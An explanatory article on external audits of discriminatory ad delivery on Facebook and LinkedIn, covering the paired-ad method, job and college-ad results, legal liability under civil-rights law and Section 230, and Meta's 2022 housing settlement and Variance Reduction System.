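# The case made by John Heidemann and colleagues for external audits and platform accountability in ad delivery

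## How ad delivery works and how the team tests it from outside

Social-media platforms sell advertising space through automated auctions, and their software determines which users see each ad. John Heidemann, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, studies whether that software delivers ads for jobs, education and other opportunities to men and women, or to Black and white users, at different rates. He writes these papers with Basileal Imana and Aleksandra Korolova of Princeton University, joined on one paper by Zeyu Shen, also of Princeton. The team argues that a platform may be responsible for a discriminatory audience even when the advertiser asked for a balanced one. It also argues that the public should not rely on companies to police themselves. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) wrote in *External Evaluation of Discrimination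 Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that self-regulation "is rarely sufficient". The team proposes independent audits, with better access than an ordinary advertiser has, and if necessary a law requiring platforms to provide that access.

### Targeting, delivery and the auction

An advertiser targets an ad by choosing who is eligible to see it, such as people in one state or people on an uploaded list of names. The platform then delivers the ad by choosing which of those people see it, which gives the platform a lot of discretion. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) aimed one $50 ad at a list that matched roughly 112,000 LinkedIn members, and LinkedIn showed it 806 times.

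Public concern began with targeting. From 2016, journalists at ProPublica showed that Facebook's targeting menus let advertisers of jobs and housing exclude people by race, age or sex, and Facebook and other platforms then restricted those menus. The restrictions don't prevent what the team calls "skew" in delivery, which is when a demographic group is over- or under-represented among the people who see an ad.

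To see how skew can arise without anyone asking for it, take an ad for pizza-delivery drivers on Facebook. The advertiser supplies a picture, some text and a link, chooses an audience, names an objective such as clicks or job applications, and sets a budget. Then, whenever an eligible person is using Facebook and a space for an ad comes up, Meta (Facebook's parent company) holds an auction among all the ads aimed at that person. The ad with the highest total value wins:

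$$\text{total value} = \text{advertiser bid} \times \text{estimated action rate} + \text{ad quality score}$$

The estimated action rate is Meta's prediction of how likely this person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click. The quality score is Meta's estimate of how good the ad's content is. Imana, Shen and colleagues stress that Meta's machine learning controls all three terms and that the advertiser sees none of them. This includes the bid, because advertisers generally set a budget and let the platform bid for them. Meta's *Bidding overview*, updated in June 2026, describes an "effective bid" that Meta calculates from the advertiser's bidding strategy, the bid amount and the probability of the desired result. Elsewhere in its documentation, Meta tells advertisers that the system bids high on an impression (a single showing of an ad) when that impression is likely to serve their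 goals, and low otherwise.

Suppose, for example, that the driver ad bids $10 per click and has a quality score worth 5 cents, and that the best competing ad has a total value of 20 cents for every user. If Meta predicts a 2% chance that a certain man will click, the driver ad's total value is 25 cents and it wins. If Meta predicts a 1% chance for a certain woman, the total value is 15 cents and the ad loses. The difference of one percentage point determines which of them sees the job ad, even though the pizza company never expressed a preference for men.

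### Rival explanations of a skewed audience

An advertiser who finds that most viewers of an ad were men cannot conclude from that alone that the estimated action rate caused the skew. The targeting may have favoured men. The advertiser may have chosen clicks as the objective, which sends the ad towards whichever group clicks more. More men than women may have been online that day. Or other advertisers may have bid more to reach women, so that an ad with a modest budget lost those auctions.

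In practice, competing bids affect who sees an ad. In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) ran the same ad to the same target audience on Facebook at daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up more than 55% of the people reached at very low budgets, but less than 45% at high budgets. That is the pattern to expect if women cost more to reach.

It is still hard to identify what causes a skew in ad delivery. In *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that was advertising help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. Between April and November 2024, the ads went disproportionately to users whom Google had labelled male. With no second ad for comparison, the skew could have come from Google's predictions of relevance, the price of reaching women, or who typed in the search terms.

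### How paired ads isolate the algorithm

Muhammad Ali and Piotr Sapiezynski of Northeastern University, with four co-authors including Korolova, found a way to separate these causes in the same 2019 study, and Heidemann's team has built on it since. The auditor runs two ads at the same time, with the same target audience, budget and objective, and compares who saw each one. Anything that affects both ads alike drops out of the comparison. For example, both ads might go to an audience that is 60% Black because fewer white users were online or because other advertisers were bidding more for them. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) explain in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* that this would not be evidence of bias in the algorithm. The auditor looks instead for a difference between the two ads' audiences. In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred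 Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) call this the only known approach that isolates the delivery algorithm's role.

Ali and colleagues used the method on ads for eleven kinds of job, all targeted at the same audience. In the most extreme cases, the people shown the ads were 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. Anyone eligible to see the lumber ad was also eligible to see the taxi ad, so the two ads faced the same competing bidders.

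They also tested whether Facebook started out neutral and skewed delivery only as men and women responded differently to the ads. They took photographs likely to appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that a person saw a white square while the image data stayed in the file. When the ads were open to all US users, those with the "masculine" pictures went to an audience that was 58% male and those with the "feminine" pictures to one that was 44% male. The invisible versions reached much the same audiences as the visible ones. Since people could not have been responding to pictures they could not see, the most likely explanation is that Facebook's software classified the images and steered the ads on that basis. A second test supports this explanation. The researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad partway through a run, and within an hour the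 sex ratios of the two audiences had reversed, with no significant change in how often men and women clicked.

### Reading sex and race from location

To compare two audiences, an auditor has to know who is in them, and platforms do not always provide that information. Facebook gave advertisers a breakdown by sex but not by race, and LinkedIn gave neither at the time of the team's 2021 audit. Both reported where an ad's viewers were, and auditors used location as a substitute for the missing demographic data.

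North Carolina publishes its voter rolls, which give each voter's name, address, sex and race. For LinkedIn, Imana and colleagues divided the state's counties into two halves and uploaded an ad audience containing only men from the first half and only women from the second. If LinkedIn then reported a viewer in a county from the first half, that viewer was presumably a man. The procedure for race is the same, except that Facebook reports media markets instead of counties. The auditor might list only Black voters from around Raleigh and only white voters from around Charlotte.

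Raleigh and Charlotte may also differ in other ways. People near Charlotte may use Facebook at different hours or be more familiar with a particular employer. The auditor therefore repeats the test with the list reversed, using white voters from Raleigh and Black voters from Charlotte. This reverses the effect of location on the measured racial difference but not the effect of race. The method still loses some viewers because people travel and because LinkedIn withholds the location when a county has very few viewers.

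### The job-ad audit of February 2021

Platforms could still defend the 2019 results by pointing to differences in qualifications. Lumber work and supermarket work call for different experience, and if more of the men in an audience have done forestry work, an algorithm that matches jobs to backgrounds will show the lumber ad to more men. US employment law allows some preference for genuine job qualifications. Imana and colleagues therefore kept the occupation fixed and varied the employer. Someone qualified to drive for one delivery company is about equally qualified to drive for another, so the comparison controls for qualifications as well as competing bids. The two companies' existing workforces still differ, and an algorithm trained on past behaviour could have learned that difference.

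The team chose three pairs:

| Job | Employer or industry with fewer women | Employer or industry with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all employees | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% across car dealers | Reeds Jewelers: 62% across jewellery stores |

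Some of these figures are rough. The Domino's figure comes from a British pay-gap report, and the figures for sales staff describe whole industries. But the team used them only to pick the pairs. A poor choice would have made skew harder to find but could not have created it.

The team ran every pair on both Facebook and LinkedIn, with three audiences for each pair, for a total of nine trials per platform. The ads linked to real vacancies, used neutral wording, and showed a company logo or an office instead of people. Each had a budget of $50 and ran for up to a day. For these trials, the team chose the objective of finding people likely to act on the ad, as an employer probably would. It later tried a different objective on Facebook.

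If delivery ignores sex, the share of women among the people who see each ad should match the share of women among the qualified people online at the time. An outsider cannot observe that second share. It is the same for both ads, however, so the auditor can skip it and compare the ads with each other. A z-test then measures whether the gap is larger than chance would readily produce:

$$z = \frac{s_1 - s_2}{\sqrt{\hat{s}(1-\hat{s})\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}$$

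Here $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the shares of women among the people who saw each ad, $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of people who saw each ad, and $\hat{s}$ is the share of women in both groups combined. The team called a gap statistically significant when z was above 1.96 or below -1.96. If there were no real difference between the ads, chance alone would produce a value that far from zero about 5% of the time.

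All nine Facebook trials showed significant skew. The Domino's ad went to relatively more men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad went to relatively more women than the Nvidia ad, consistent with the gender makeup of the companies' workforces. For the sales jobs, the z-score was at least 11, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. These results are from early 2021, and Meta has since changed how it delivers job ads.

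LinkedIn looked different. Imana and colleagues published their counts for one of the three audiences, and a reader can run the test on them. The calculation here is a fresh one from those counts, not a quotation of the paper's own results. Where LinkedIn disclosed the county, the Domino's ad had 474 impressions, 233 of them to women, and the Instacart ad had 426, of which 232 were to women. That is 49.2% against 54.5%. The combined share is 465 out of 900, or 51.7%, so

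$$z = \frac{0.545 - 0.492}{\sqrt{0.517 \times 0.483 \times \left(\frac{1}{426}+\frac{1}{474}\right)}} \approx 1.59$$

which falls short of 1.96. The gap does run in the direction of the two workforces, and the same gap would have been significant with about half as many impressions again, so this trial alone does not rule out a modest skew. The other pairs give less reason for suspicion. For Nvidia and Netflix the shares of women were 52.7% and 53.1%, and z is only 0.15. For Leith and Reeds z is about 1.56, but there it was the car dealer's ad that went to relatively more women, the reverse of what the workforces would predict.

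One of the nine LinkedIn trials crossed the significance threshold, and only barely. This is weak evidence of skew, because nine independent trials on a platform with no skew would produce at least one significant result about 37% of the time. The LinkedIn trials also serve as a check on the method, because if the paired design itself produced skew, it should have done so on both platforms.

Comparing paired ads traces the skew to Facebook's algorithm but does not test whether the algorithm's predictions are correct. Women may really be more likely than men to respond to an Instacart ad, in which case Facebook's predictions were accurate. Corpus and Koenecke list unequal engagement rates among the main causes of skew, and cite work showing that, where such differences exist, forcing equal delivery makes an ad system perform worse. Imana and colleagues consider the accuracy of these predictions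 irrelevant, because a person's likelihood of clicking is not a qualification for the job, and skew based on it may be unlawful even when it is good for business.

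## When a platform may be liable for skewed delivery

Heidemann's team argues that a platform may break the law even when the advertiser has done nothing wrong. Suppose an employer aims a job ad at an audience with about as many women as men. A paired-ad audit rules out rival bids and other causes that affect both ads alike, so the remaining difference between the two ads' audiences comes from the platform's own choices. A law that forbids unequal outcomes regardless of intent can therefore apply to the platform.

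The team has been cautious about saying that platforms are legally liable for skewed delivery. In the 2021 paper on job ads, Imana and colleagues wrote that their work "does not advocate a position on the legal question". They nevertheless read Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 that bans employment discrimination, as covering the outcomes of ad delivery, and concluded that Facebook's algorithms "may be responsible for unlawful discriminatory outcomes". In the 2024 paper on education ads, Imana and colleagues wrote that Meta "may be liable" under disparate impact, a doctrine that can make a practice unlawful because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent.

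### The advertiser's choice of objective

A platform's most obvious defence is that the advertiser asked for the skew. An employer who chooses "conversions" as the objective wants Facebook to find people likely to apply. If Facebook predicts that men are more likely to apply to Domino's, showing the ad mostly to men carries out the employer's request.

The team tested this defence by running its three pairs of job ads again on Facebook with the objective set to "reach", which asks Facebook to show the ad to as many people in the target audience as possible. An employer who chooses reach has expressed no preference about who responds. The gap between the paired ads narrowed for all three kinds of job, but it did not disappear:

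| Job | Significant trials, conversions | Significant trials, reach |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Software engineer | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Sales associate | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Seven of the nine reach trials showed a statistically significant skew, far more than chance would be likely to produce. Imana and colleagues conclude that the platform is responsible for this skew, because the advertiser didn't ask for a male audience or for one likely to respond to the ad.

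The narrowing suggests that asking for conversions adds to the skew. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for skew under reach, because the two ads in each pair ran together, but the team ran the reach ads and the conversion ads at different times. It is also harder to say who is responsible for the additional skew. The team thinks the platform may still be responsible, because it alone decides how to pursue an objective and it knows which ads are for jobs. It could correct the skew or stop offering the conversion objective to employers.

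### The education-ad audit

The team next looked at college ads. Black students make up 25% of the student body at for-profit colleges in the US and 14% at public ones. For-profit colleges have a history of aggressively recruiting racial minorities, and their students tend to earn less and default on more loans than comparable students elsewhere. If Meta's algorithm had learned from past recruitment, it might show ads for these colleges disproportionately to Black users even when the college had asked for a balanced audience.

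Imana and colleagues paired three for-profit colleges with three public ones, such as Strayer University, where 79% of students are Black, with Colorado State University, where 7% are. They chose colleges that were not very selective and offered part-time degrees online, so that neither school grades nor distance should matter much. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $50 budget, to an audience of 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters from North Carolina. The team ran every pair twice, swapping the regions from which it drew Black and white voters, for six trials in total between April 2023 and April 2024.

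The ads in these trials were deliberately bland. They showed a campus or a logo, and their wording differed only in the name of the college. In all six trials, the for-profit college's ad went to a more heavily Black audience than the public college's ad. The difference was statistically significant in five trials, and remained so after the team used a stricter threshold to account for running several tests. The Equal Rights Center's *Complaint* (2025), which opened a lawsuit based on this audit, reports that in one of those five trials the audience was 54.0% Black for the for-profit college's ad and 46.6% Black for the public college's.

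The team then switched to ads that the colleges had used themselves. The for-profit colleges' ads showed Black faces more often than white ones, and the public colleges' ads showed white faces more often, so the team chose an ad typical of each. The skew grew and became significant for all three pairs. In one trial, the two audiences were 54.6% and 42.4% Black. These ads better reflect practice, but the colleges' choice of faces contributed to the result, so the bland ads are better evidence of Meta's own responsibility.

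A third set of trials used for-profit colleges that authorities had sued or fined over deceptive marketing. Meta delivered DeVry University's ad to an audience that was 52% Black and Colorado State's to one that was 44% Black, although both ads ran at the same time with the same target audience. The skew was significant for two of the three pairs. These trials also used the colleges' real ad styles.

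The pairing is less close than it was for jobs. A Black user may be more likely to have heard of Strayer, or to have a relative who went there, and the team acknowledges that it could reduce such differences but not eliminate them. The team also ran all its college ads with the "traffic" objective, under which Meta seeks visits to the college's website. Meta could therefore say that the advertiser had asked for people likely to click. The 2021 reach trials are not enough to fully rebut that defense, because they tested job ads on an earlier version of Meta's system.

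### Who has to explain the skew

In a disparate-impact case, the plaintiff must identify a particular practice and show that it causes a disparity. The burden then shifts to the defendant to justify the practice. Under Title VII and some similar laws, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have served the same purpose. This shift in burden helps outside auditors, because a paired audit can show that the delivery algorithm causes a disparity but not how.

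Meta has justified its ad delivery on the grounds of relevance. After the 2021 audit, a spokesperson told The Intercept that the system uses many signals to show people the ads "they will be most interested in". Its reply to the college audit was vaguer. Meta said that fairness in ads was a challenge for the whole industry and that it was working on it with civil rights groups, academics and regulators. Two years earlier, it had answered a complaint about job ads in nearly the same words, as Insurance Journal reported in *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022).

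Korolova told The Intercept that outsiders can't test the claim about relevance. A skewed audience might reflect what people want, biases in the data that trained the algorithm, or clicking habits that have little to do with what people do afterwards. Korolova therefore thinks Meta should have to prove the claim. A court would require Meta to do so only after the other side had proved the disparity and its cause.

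Meta might be able to prove that its predictions are accurate, but some lawyers think that would be no excuse. Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, draws on *Henderson v. United States*, a 1950 decision about segregated railway dining cars. The Supreme Court held that low average demand among Black passengers did not justify refusing service to a particular one. Brody used to lead the legal team that developed the Equal Rights Center's case, so this is an advocate's reading. His argument is a good answer to the idea that a woman should miss a job ad because other women seldom click on it. But the railway had turned away someone who asked to be served, while a Facebook user has not asked for the ad and may find the job elsewhere. A defendant in a disparate-impact case can also try to show that a legitimate business need requires the practice, and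 accurate predictions could help show that.

### Federal law on jobs and education

Title VII covers employers, employment agencies and unions. It does not mention advertising platforms, and Imana and colleagues say it is unclear whether it applies to them. To be liable under Title VII, a platform would most plausibly have to count as an employment agency.

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, has so far acted against employers. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, reported that the agency had found reasonable cause to believe that seven employers, including Capital One, broke the law by excluding women or older workers from job ads on Facebook. Those cases concerned targeting. In December 2022 Real Women in Trucking, an association of women truck drivers, asked the EEOC to hold Meta responsible for delivery. AARP (2023), whose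 foundation joined the case on behalf of older workers, describes it as a request to extend the agency's earlier position on employers to Meta. The evidence includes about 80 ads from Meta's public archive that reached skewed audiences. Most archived ads have no matched ad for comparison, so rival bids or the employer's own choices could explain some of the skew. Paired audits would help to separate those causes from the effect of Meta's delivery system.

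If Title VII applies, a platform might invoke the statute's exception for a "bona fide occupational qualification", a defence the team had in mind when it designed its job pairs. The exception applies only when a job requires a person of a particular sex, religion or national origin, and never to race, so differences in skill would more naturally come in when the platform tries to justify a disparate impact. The team's pairs are useful there too, because they hold qualifications roughly constant.

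Federal education law is a weaker basis for liability. Imana and colleagues point to Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans racial discrimination in federally funded schools. But Title VI binds recipients of federal financial assistance, and selling ads to a college that receives it does not obviously make Meta a recipient. Private plaintiffs face another obstacle. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court held that individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact rules under Title VI. They have to prove intentional discrimination, which an audit of outcomes alone cannot do.

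The federal government could still bring its own disparate-impact cases, but in April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to give such enforcement low priority. The EEOC is therefore unlikely to take up a novel theory against Meta. The order could not repeal the disparate-impact provisions that Congress wrote into Title VII, so workers can still sue under them after going through the EEOC's process.

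### The case in Washington, D.C.

State and local law has become the more promising route to liability. The Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation in Washington, sued Meta in February 2025 on behalf of Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District of Columbia. The suit relies entirely on local law, and its factual claims about college ads are based largely on the 2024 audit.

The D.C. Human Rights Act avoids several of the difficulties with federal law. It bans discrimination in "public accommodations", which it defines to include anyone who provides a service to people in the District, whether or not they have a physical location there or charge for the service. It also bans practices that have the "effect or consequence" of violating its other provisions. The Equal Rights Center argues that personalised ads are part of the service Meta provides in return for users' data,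 and that Black users receive a worse version of that service.

Meta asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that the case should be governed by a narrower provision on discriminatory advertising, which forbids ads indicating that a business will refuse someone service. None of the college ads did that. Judge Yvonne Williams rejected the argument in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) because the complaint was about who received the ads, not their content. Meta also argued that the Equal Rights Center had failed to allege intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact. Williams held that the group had identified a specific practice, steering ads by algorithm, and connected it to a disparity in what Black users saw.

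This ruling advances the team's argument because a court accepted that a delivery algorithm can be the practice at issue in a disparate-impact claim. But at that stage a judge must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Williams did not decide whether the audit was sound. A trial court's ruling also does not bind courts elsewhere. Meta objected that the complaint contained no facts about how many Black users in the District had received the ads. The judge did not need to resolve that objection to let the case proceed, but it could matter at trial because the audit's main tests used voters in North Carolina.

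The lawsuit also makes a claim that does not depend on disparate impact. Meta tells users that it selects ads for their relevance and value to each person. The Equal Rights Center argues that if race influences the selection, that description is misleading and violates the District's consumer protection law. Williams let this claim proceed as well. Brody recommends consumer law to other states partly because it would still apply if courts weakened disparate-impact liability.

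### Section 230

Meta's broadest defence is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which protects online services from liability as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Colleges and employers write the ads, and Meta contends that a lawsuit over ad delivery treats the company as the ads' publisher.

Imana and colleagues, following an earlier legal analysis of Google's ads, thought a platform's liability might depend on the source of the skew. Section 230 may protect the platform if the skew follows from an objective the advertiser chose, but may not if the platform's algorithm alone produced it. The reach trials are therefore relevant to immunity as well as responsibility.

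Williams tied immunity to where the harm originates. An ad for a for-profit college is lawful, and the alleged harm comes from steering it towards people because of their race. The D.C. Superior Court held that immunity requires more than the kind of connection Meta could point to here, which is that without the colleges' ads there would be nothing to steer.

A California appeals court had reached a similar result in September 2023 in *Liapes v. Facebook*. Samantha Liapes, who was 48, alleged that Facebook had kept life insurance ads from her because of her age and sex. The court held that Facebook is "more akin to a content developer" when its algorithm uses those traits to choose an audience, so Section 230 does not protect it. The ruling gives less support to claims of disparate impact. California's civil rights statute, the Unruh Act, generally requires intentional discrimination, and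 the case went ahead because Liapes alleged that the algorithm used age and sex directly. Skewed outcomes can be evidence of intentional discrimination but cannot prove it by themselves, and an outside audit does not reveal which data the algorithm uses.

Goldman (2023), in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?*, criticized the ruling, arguing that the judges had treated publishing an ad like selling goods in a shop and had overlooked that insurers routinely set life insurance prices by age and sex. The first objection applies to ad delivery generally. The second is weaker for jobs, where the law does not usually let an employer treat women differently because they are a different commercial risk.

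Other courts have protected recommendation algorithms. The daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting sued Meta, alleging that Facebook's algorithms had radicalised the killer. Two courts dismissed the case, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in October 2025, according to Insurance Journal (2025). That refusal sets no precedent. The facts also differ from those of an ad audit because the alleged harm came from what the posts said. A judge who dismissed a suit over ads for counterfeit goods drew a similar distinction, noting that the plaintiff had not alleged that the ads were discriminatory, according to MediaPost's *Judge Throws Out Suit Against Meta Over Ads For Counterfeits*.

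Two judges on the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, would go further than the D.C. court. In *Doe v. Meta*, the Ninth Circuit applied existing law on Section 230, but the two judges wrote separate, nonbinding opinions urging a narrower reading. Forster (2026), in *Section 230 is starting to show its cracks*, explains that both would deny immunity to modern algorithms that tailor content to individual users. That would include Meta's ad delivery.

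The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, warns that removing immunity from all recommendation algorithms would greatly damage online speech. In *Patterson v. Meta Platforms*, which New York's highest court scheduled for argument in September 2026, the institute proposed keeping immunity unless an algorithm contributes materially to the illegality in a way that goes beyond amplifying speech. Discriminatory ad delivery has a good chance of meeting that test, because a neutral job ad becomes part of a wrong only when the platform withholds it from women. A platform that shows a defamatory post to more people, by contrast, amplifies a wrong that the post's author committed.

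Meta has asked the Supreme Court to settle related questions. In August 2026 it sought review of a Massachusetts decision that had allowed the state to sue over addictive design features, as MLex's *Meta seeks US Supreme Court ruling on Section 230, addictive algorithms* (2026) reported, and it filed a petition in a Nevada case the same month. The Ninth Circuit had just ruled against Meta on August 10, holding that a company cannot appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case under Section 230. EPIC, a privacy group that supported the plaintiffs, explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that a company may have to hand over internal documents while it waits to appeal. In a case about ad delivery, those documents could show how the algorithm chose the audience, which a paired audit does not explain.

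## What Meta's 2022 settlement required and what its system achieved

In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta over housing ads, and the two sides filed a settlement the same day. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System (VRS), software that makes the people who see a housing ad more closely resemble the audience the advertiser made eligible to see it. Heidemann's team later tested VRS from outside the company and found that it reduced racial skew in ads labelled as housing, but that those ads reached fewer people for the same money.

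### The lawsuit and the terms

The case grew out of a 2018 Fair Housing Act complaint by officials at the federal housing department. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms* lists three allegations. Meta had let advertisers use race, sex and other protected traits to decide who could see housing ads. Its "Lookalike Audience" tool, later renamed "Special Ad Audience", used such traits in finding people who resembled a group the advertiser had chosen. And its delivery algorithms relied partly on those traits to decide which eligible users saw an ad. The Justice Department alleged both disparate impact and intentional discrimination, the latter because Meta had designed algorithms that used protected traits.

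Meta denied wrongdoing. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Joint Motion for Approval* (2022), which Meta co-signed, the company also disputed that the Fair Housing Act applied to the conduct. Because the parties settled, no court decided that question, and the case sets no precedent for holding platforms liable for ad delivery.

Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed. It stopped offering Special Ad Audience for housing ads and did not let those ads use targeting options related to protected traits. Meta also had until December 2022 to build its Variance Reduction System (VRS) and agree with the department on the targets it had to meet. If they failed to agree, the settlement would lapse and the department could go back to court. They reached an agreement,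 which extended the settlement to June 27, 2026. In return, the government gave up its existing claims and promised not to sue Meta over the same allegations during the settlement's term.

### Eligible ratio, delivery ratio and variance

The settlement compares two shares for each demographic group. The eligible ratio describes who was available to see the ad, and the delivery ratio describes who saw it:

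$$\text{eligible ratio}_g = \frac{\text{impressions of all ads on eligible users in group } g \text{, last 30 days}}{\text{impressions of all ads on all eligible users, last 30 days}}$$

$$\text{delivery ratio}_g = \frac{\text{impressions of this ad on users in group } g}{\text{all impressions of this ad}}$$

The variance is half the sum of the absolute differences between them:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|\text{eligible ratio}_g - \text{delivery ratio}_g\right|$$

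Suppose that Black users received 42% of the recent ads shown to an eligible audience and white users received 58%. Meta then gives Black users 62% of a new ad's impressions and white users 38%. The variance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.42-0.62| + |0.58-0.38|\right) = 0.20$$

or 20%. To match the eligible ratio, Meta would have to move a fifth of the ad's impressions from Black users to white users. In practice, Meta calculates racial variance over four groups (African American, Hispanic, white and other).

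This baseline gives more weight to heavy users. Someone who saw 3,000 ads in the past month counts ten times as much as someone who saw 300. This is a sensible way to measure who was available to see ads, but it also ties the standard to Meta's past delivery. In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, a guide for the advocacy group Upturn that drew on feedback from Korolova and Imana, Ebadolahi (2025) argues that a fairness goal should not depend on earlier delivery outcomes.

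The settlement doesn't require a low variance for every ad. It sets targets for "coverage", the percentage of housing ads whose variance stays within 5% or 10%. Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance, published the results in Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and in later reports, including Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024). For ads with more than 1,000 impressions, the figures were:

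| Coverage measure | Final target | January–April 2023 | May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance within 10% | 91.7% | 89.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance within 5% | 84.5% | 81.6% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance within 10% | 81.0% | 77.2% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance within 5% | 61.0% | 56.7% | 68.8% |

The final targets took effect at the end of 2023. Lower targets applied in the first period, and Meta met those too. Smaller ads with at least 300 impressions had slightly lower targets, and ads with fewer than 300 were exempt.

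### How VRS changes who sees an ad

Roy Austin, then Meta's vice president of civil rights, explained in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that VRS waits until a large enough group has seen an ad, compares that group with the eligible audience, and keeps measuring and correcting throughout the campaign.

VRS makes the correction in the auction by multiplying the bid that Meta enters for a particular user, which raises or lowers the ad's chance of winning. In the earlier pizza-driver example, the ad was worth 15 cents for the woman and lost to one worth 20 cents. If VRS multiplied the $10 bid by 1.6, the driver ad would be worth 21 cents and would win.

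A machine-learning module sets a multiplier that raises or lowers a bid. It uses a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement to predict which multiplier will bring the audience closer to the target. It doesn't receive the user's sex or race. Advertisers don't see the multiplier or its effect on what they pay.

To measure variance, Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surnames and postcodes. It assigns a user to a racial group if the estimated probability is above 50%. It then adds random noise to the counts (a technique called differential privacy) so that nobody can use them to work out an individual's estimated race.

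### What Guidehouse could check

Meta proposed and paid the reviewer, Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. The settlement still gave the reviewer's independence some protection by ruling out any firm that either side had already consulted on the matter and letting the court settle disputes over what information Meta had to provide.

For each housing ad with at least 300 impressions, Guidehouse received the impression counts for each group and Meta's own variance figure. It recalculated variance and coverage and found no difference from Meta's results. This confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the impression counts themselves, because Guidehouse had no data on individual users and ran no ads of its own. Some ads had incomplete data, so in 2024 Guidehouse recalculated coverage as if those ads had all failed. Coverage for race at the 10% variance threshold fell only from 85.5% to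 85.3%.

Guidehouse also tested Meta's software on invented users based on census data. In the 2023 test, Meta's privacy noise made the company's compliance look worse, raising the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7% and cutting the share of ads within 5% from 54.2% to 32.9%. The rule for assigning race had a larger effect at the 10% threshold. When Guidehouse required a probability of 60% instead of 50%, the share of invented ads within 10% fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. In 2024, with different invented data, results under the two rules differed by only about two percentage points. Guidehouse accepted Meta's 50% rule as standard practice.

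Imana and colleagues objected that noise makes independent checks harder, since Meta could blame it for any discrepancy an outsider finds. They also wrote that Meta had not told the reviewer how much noise it added. That seems wrong or out of date, because Guidehouse's 2024 report refers to a January 2023 agreement that defines the noise settings.

### Could Meta comply without helping anyone?

In their 2025 evaluation, Imana and colleagues argue that Meta could meet the settlement's terms without giving more people a chance to see a housing ad. Their first objection is to counting impressions instead of people. If Meta showed an ad once each to 100 men and 100 times to one woman, both sexes would have 100 impressions. With an evenly divided eligible audience, the variance would be zero, although 100 times as many men had seen the ad. The example is extreme, and the team doesn't claim that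 Meta delivers ads this way, but no one could detect it from the compliance figures. The team recommends measuring reach, the number of different people who see an ad.

The coverage targets leave another gap because they count every ad equally, however many impressions it receives. The 81% target for race allows 19% of ads to miss the threshold, so Meta could meet the target without correcting its largest ads. Heidemann and colleagues sampled about 33,000 US political ads from 2024, for which Meta publishes data, and found that the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions, compared with about 19% for ads chosen at random.

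There is no evidence that Meta exempted its largest housing ads. The U.S. Department of Justice said in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* that VRS would operate on all of them. Guidehouse's figures for mid-2024 are also mildly reassuring. Racial variance was within 10% for 85.5% of ads with more than 1,000 impressions, compared with 83.8% of all ads with at least 300. But an ad with 1,000 impressions is still small, so this is weak evidence about the biggest campaigns. Guidehouse could have checked those campaigns without new access, because it already had the impression count and variance for each ad.

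The terms also set no minimum for how many people see an ad. If an ad reaches 600 men and 400 women, Meta can equalise the numbers by showing it to 200 fewer men, which benefits no women. Critics call this "levelling down".

Ebadolahi adds that the system covers too few traits and too few kinds of ad. The Fair Housing Act also protects religion, disability, family status and national origin, but VRS corrects only for sex and race, and it treats those two separately. If an eligible audience were evenly divided by sex and race, an ad shown only to Black men and white women could score zero variance on both measures even though no Black woman saw it. The system also does not cover college ads, which the team audited in 2024.

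### Running the same ad with and without VRS

The team's 2025 experiment was the first independent test of VRS on real ads. The researchers took ads unrelated to housing and ran each one with and without the housing label. Public statements by Meta and the Justice Department indicated that the label would turn VRS on. The researchers could not run a housing ad with VRS off, because Meta requires advertisers to label housing ads.

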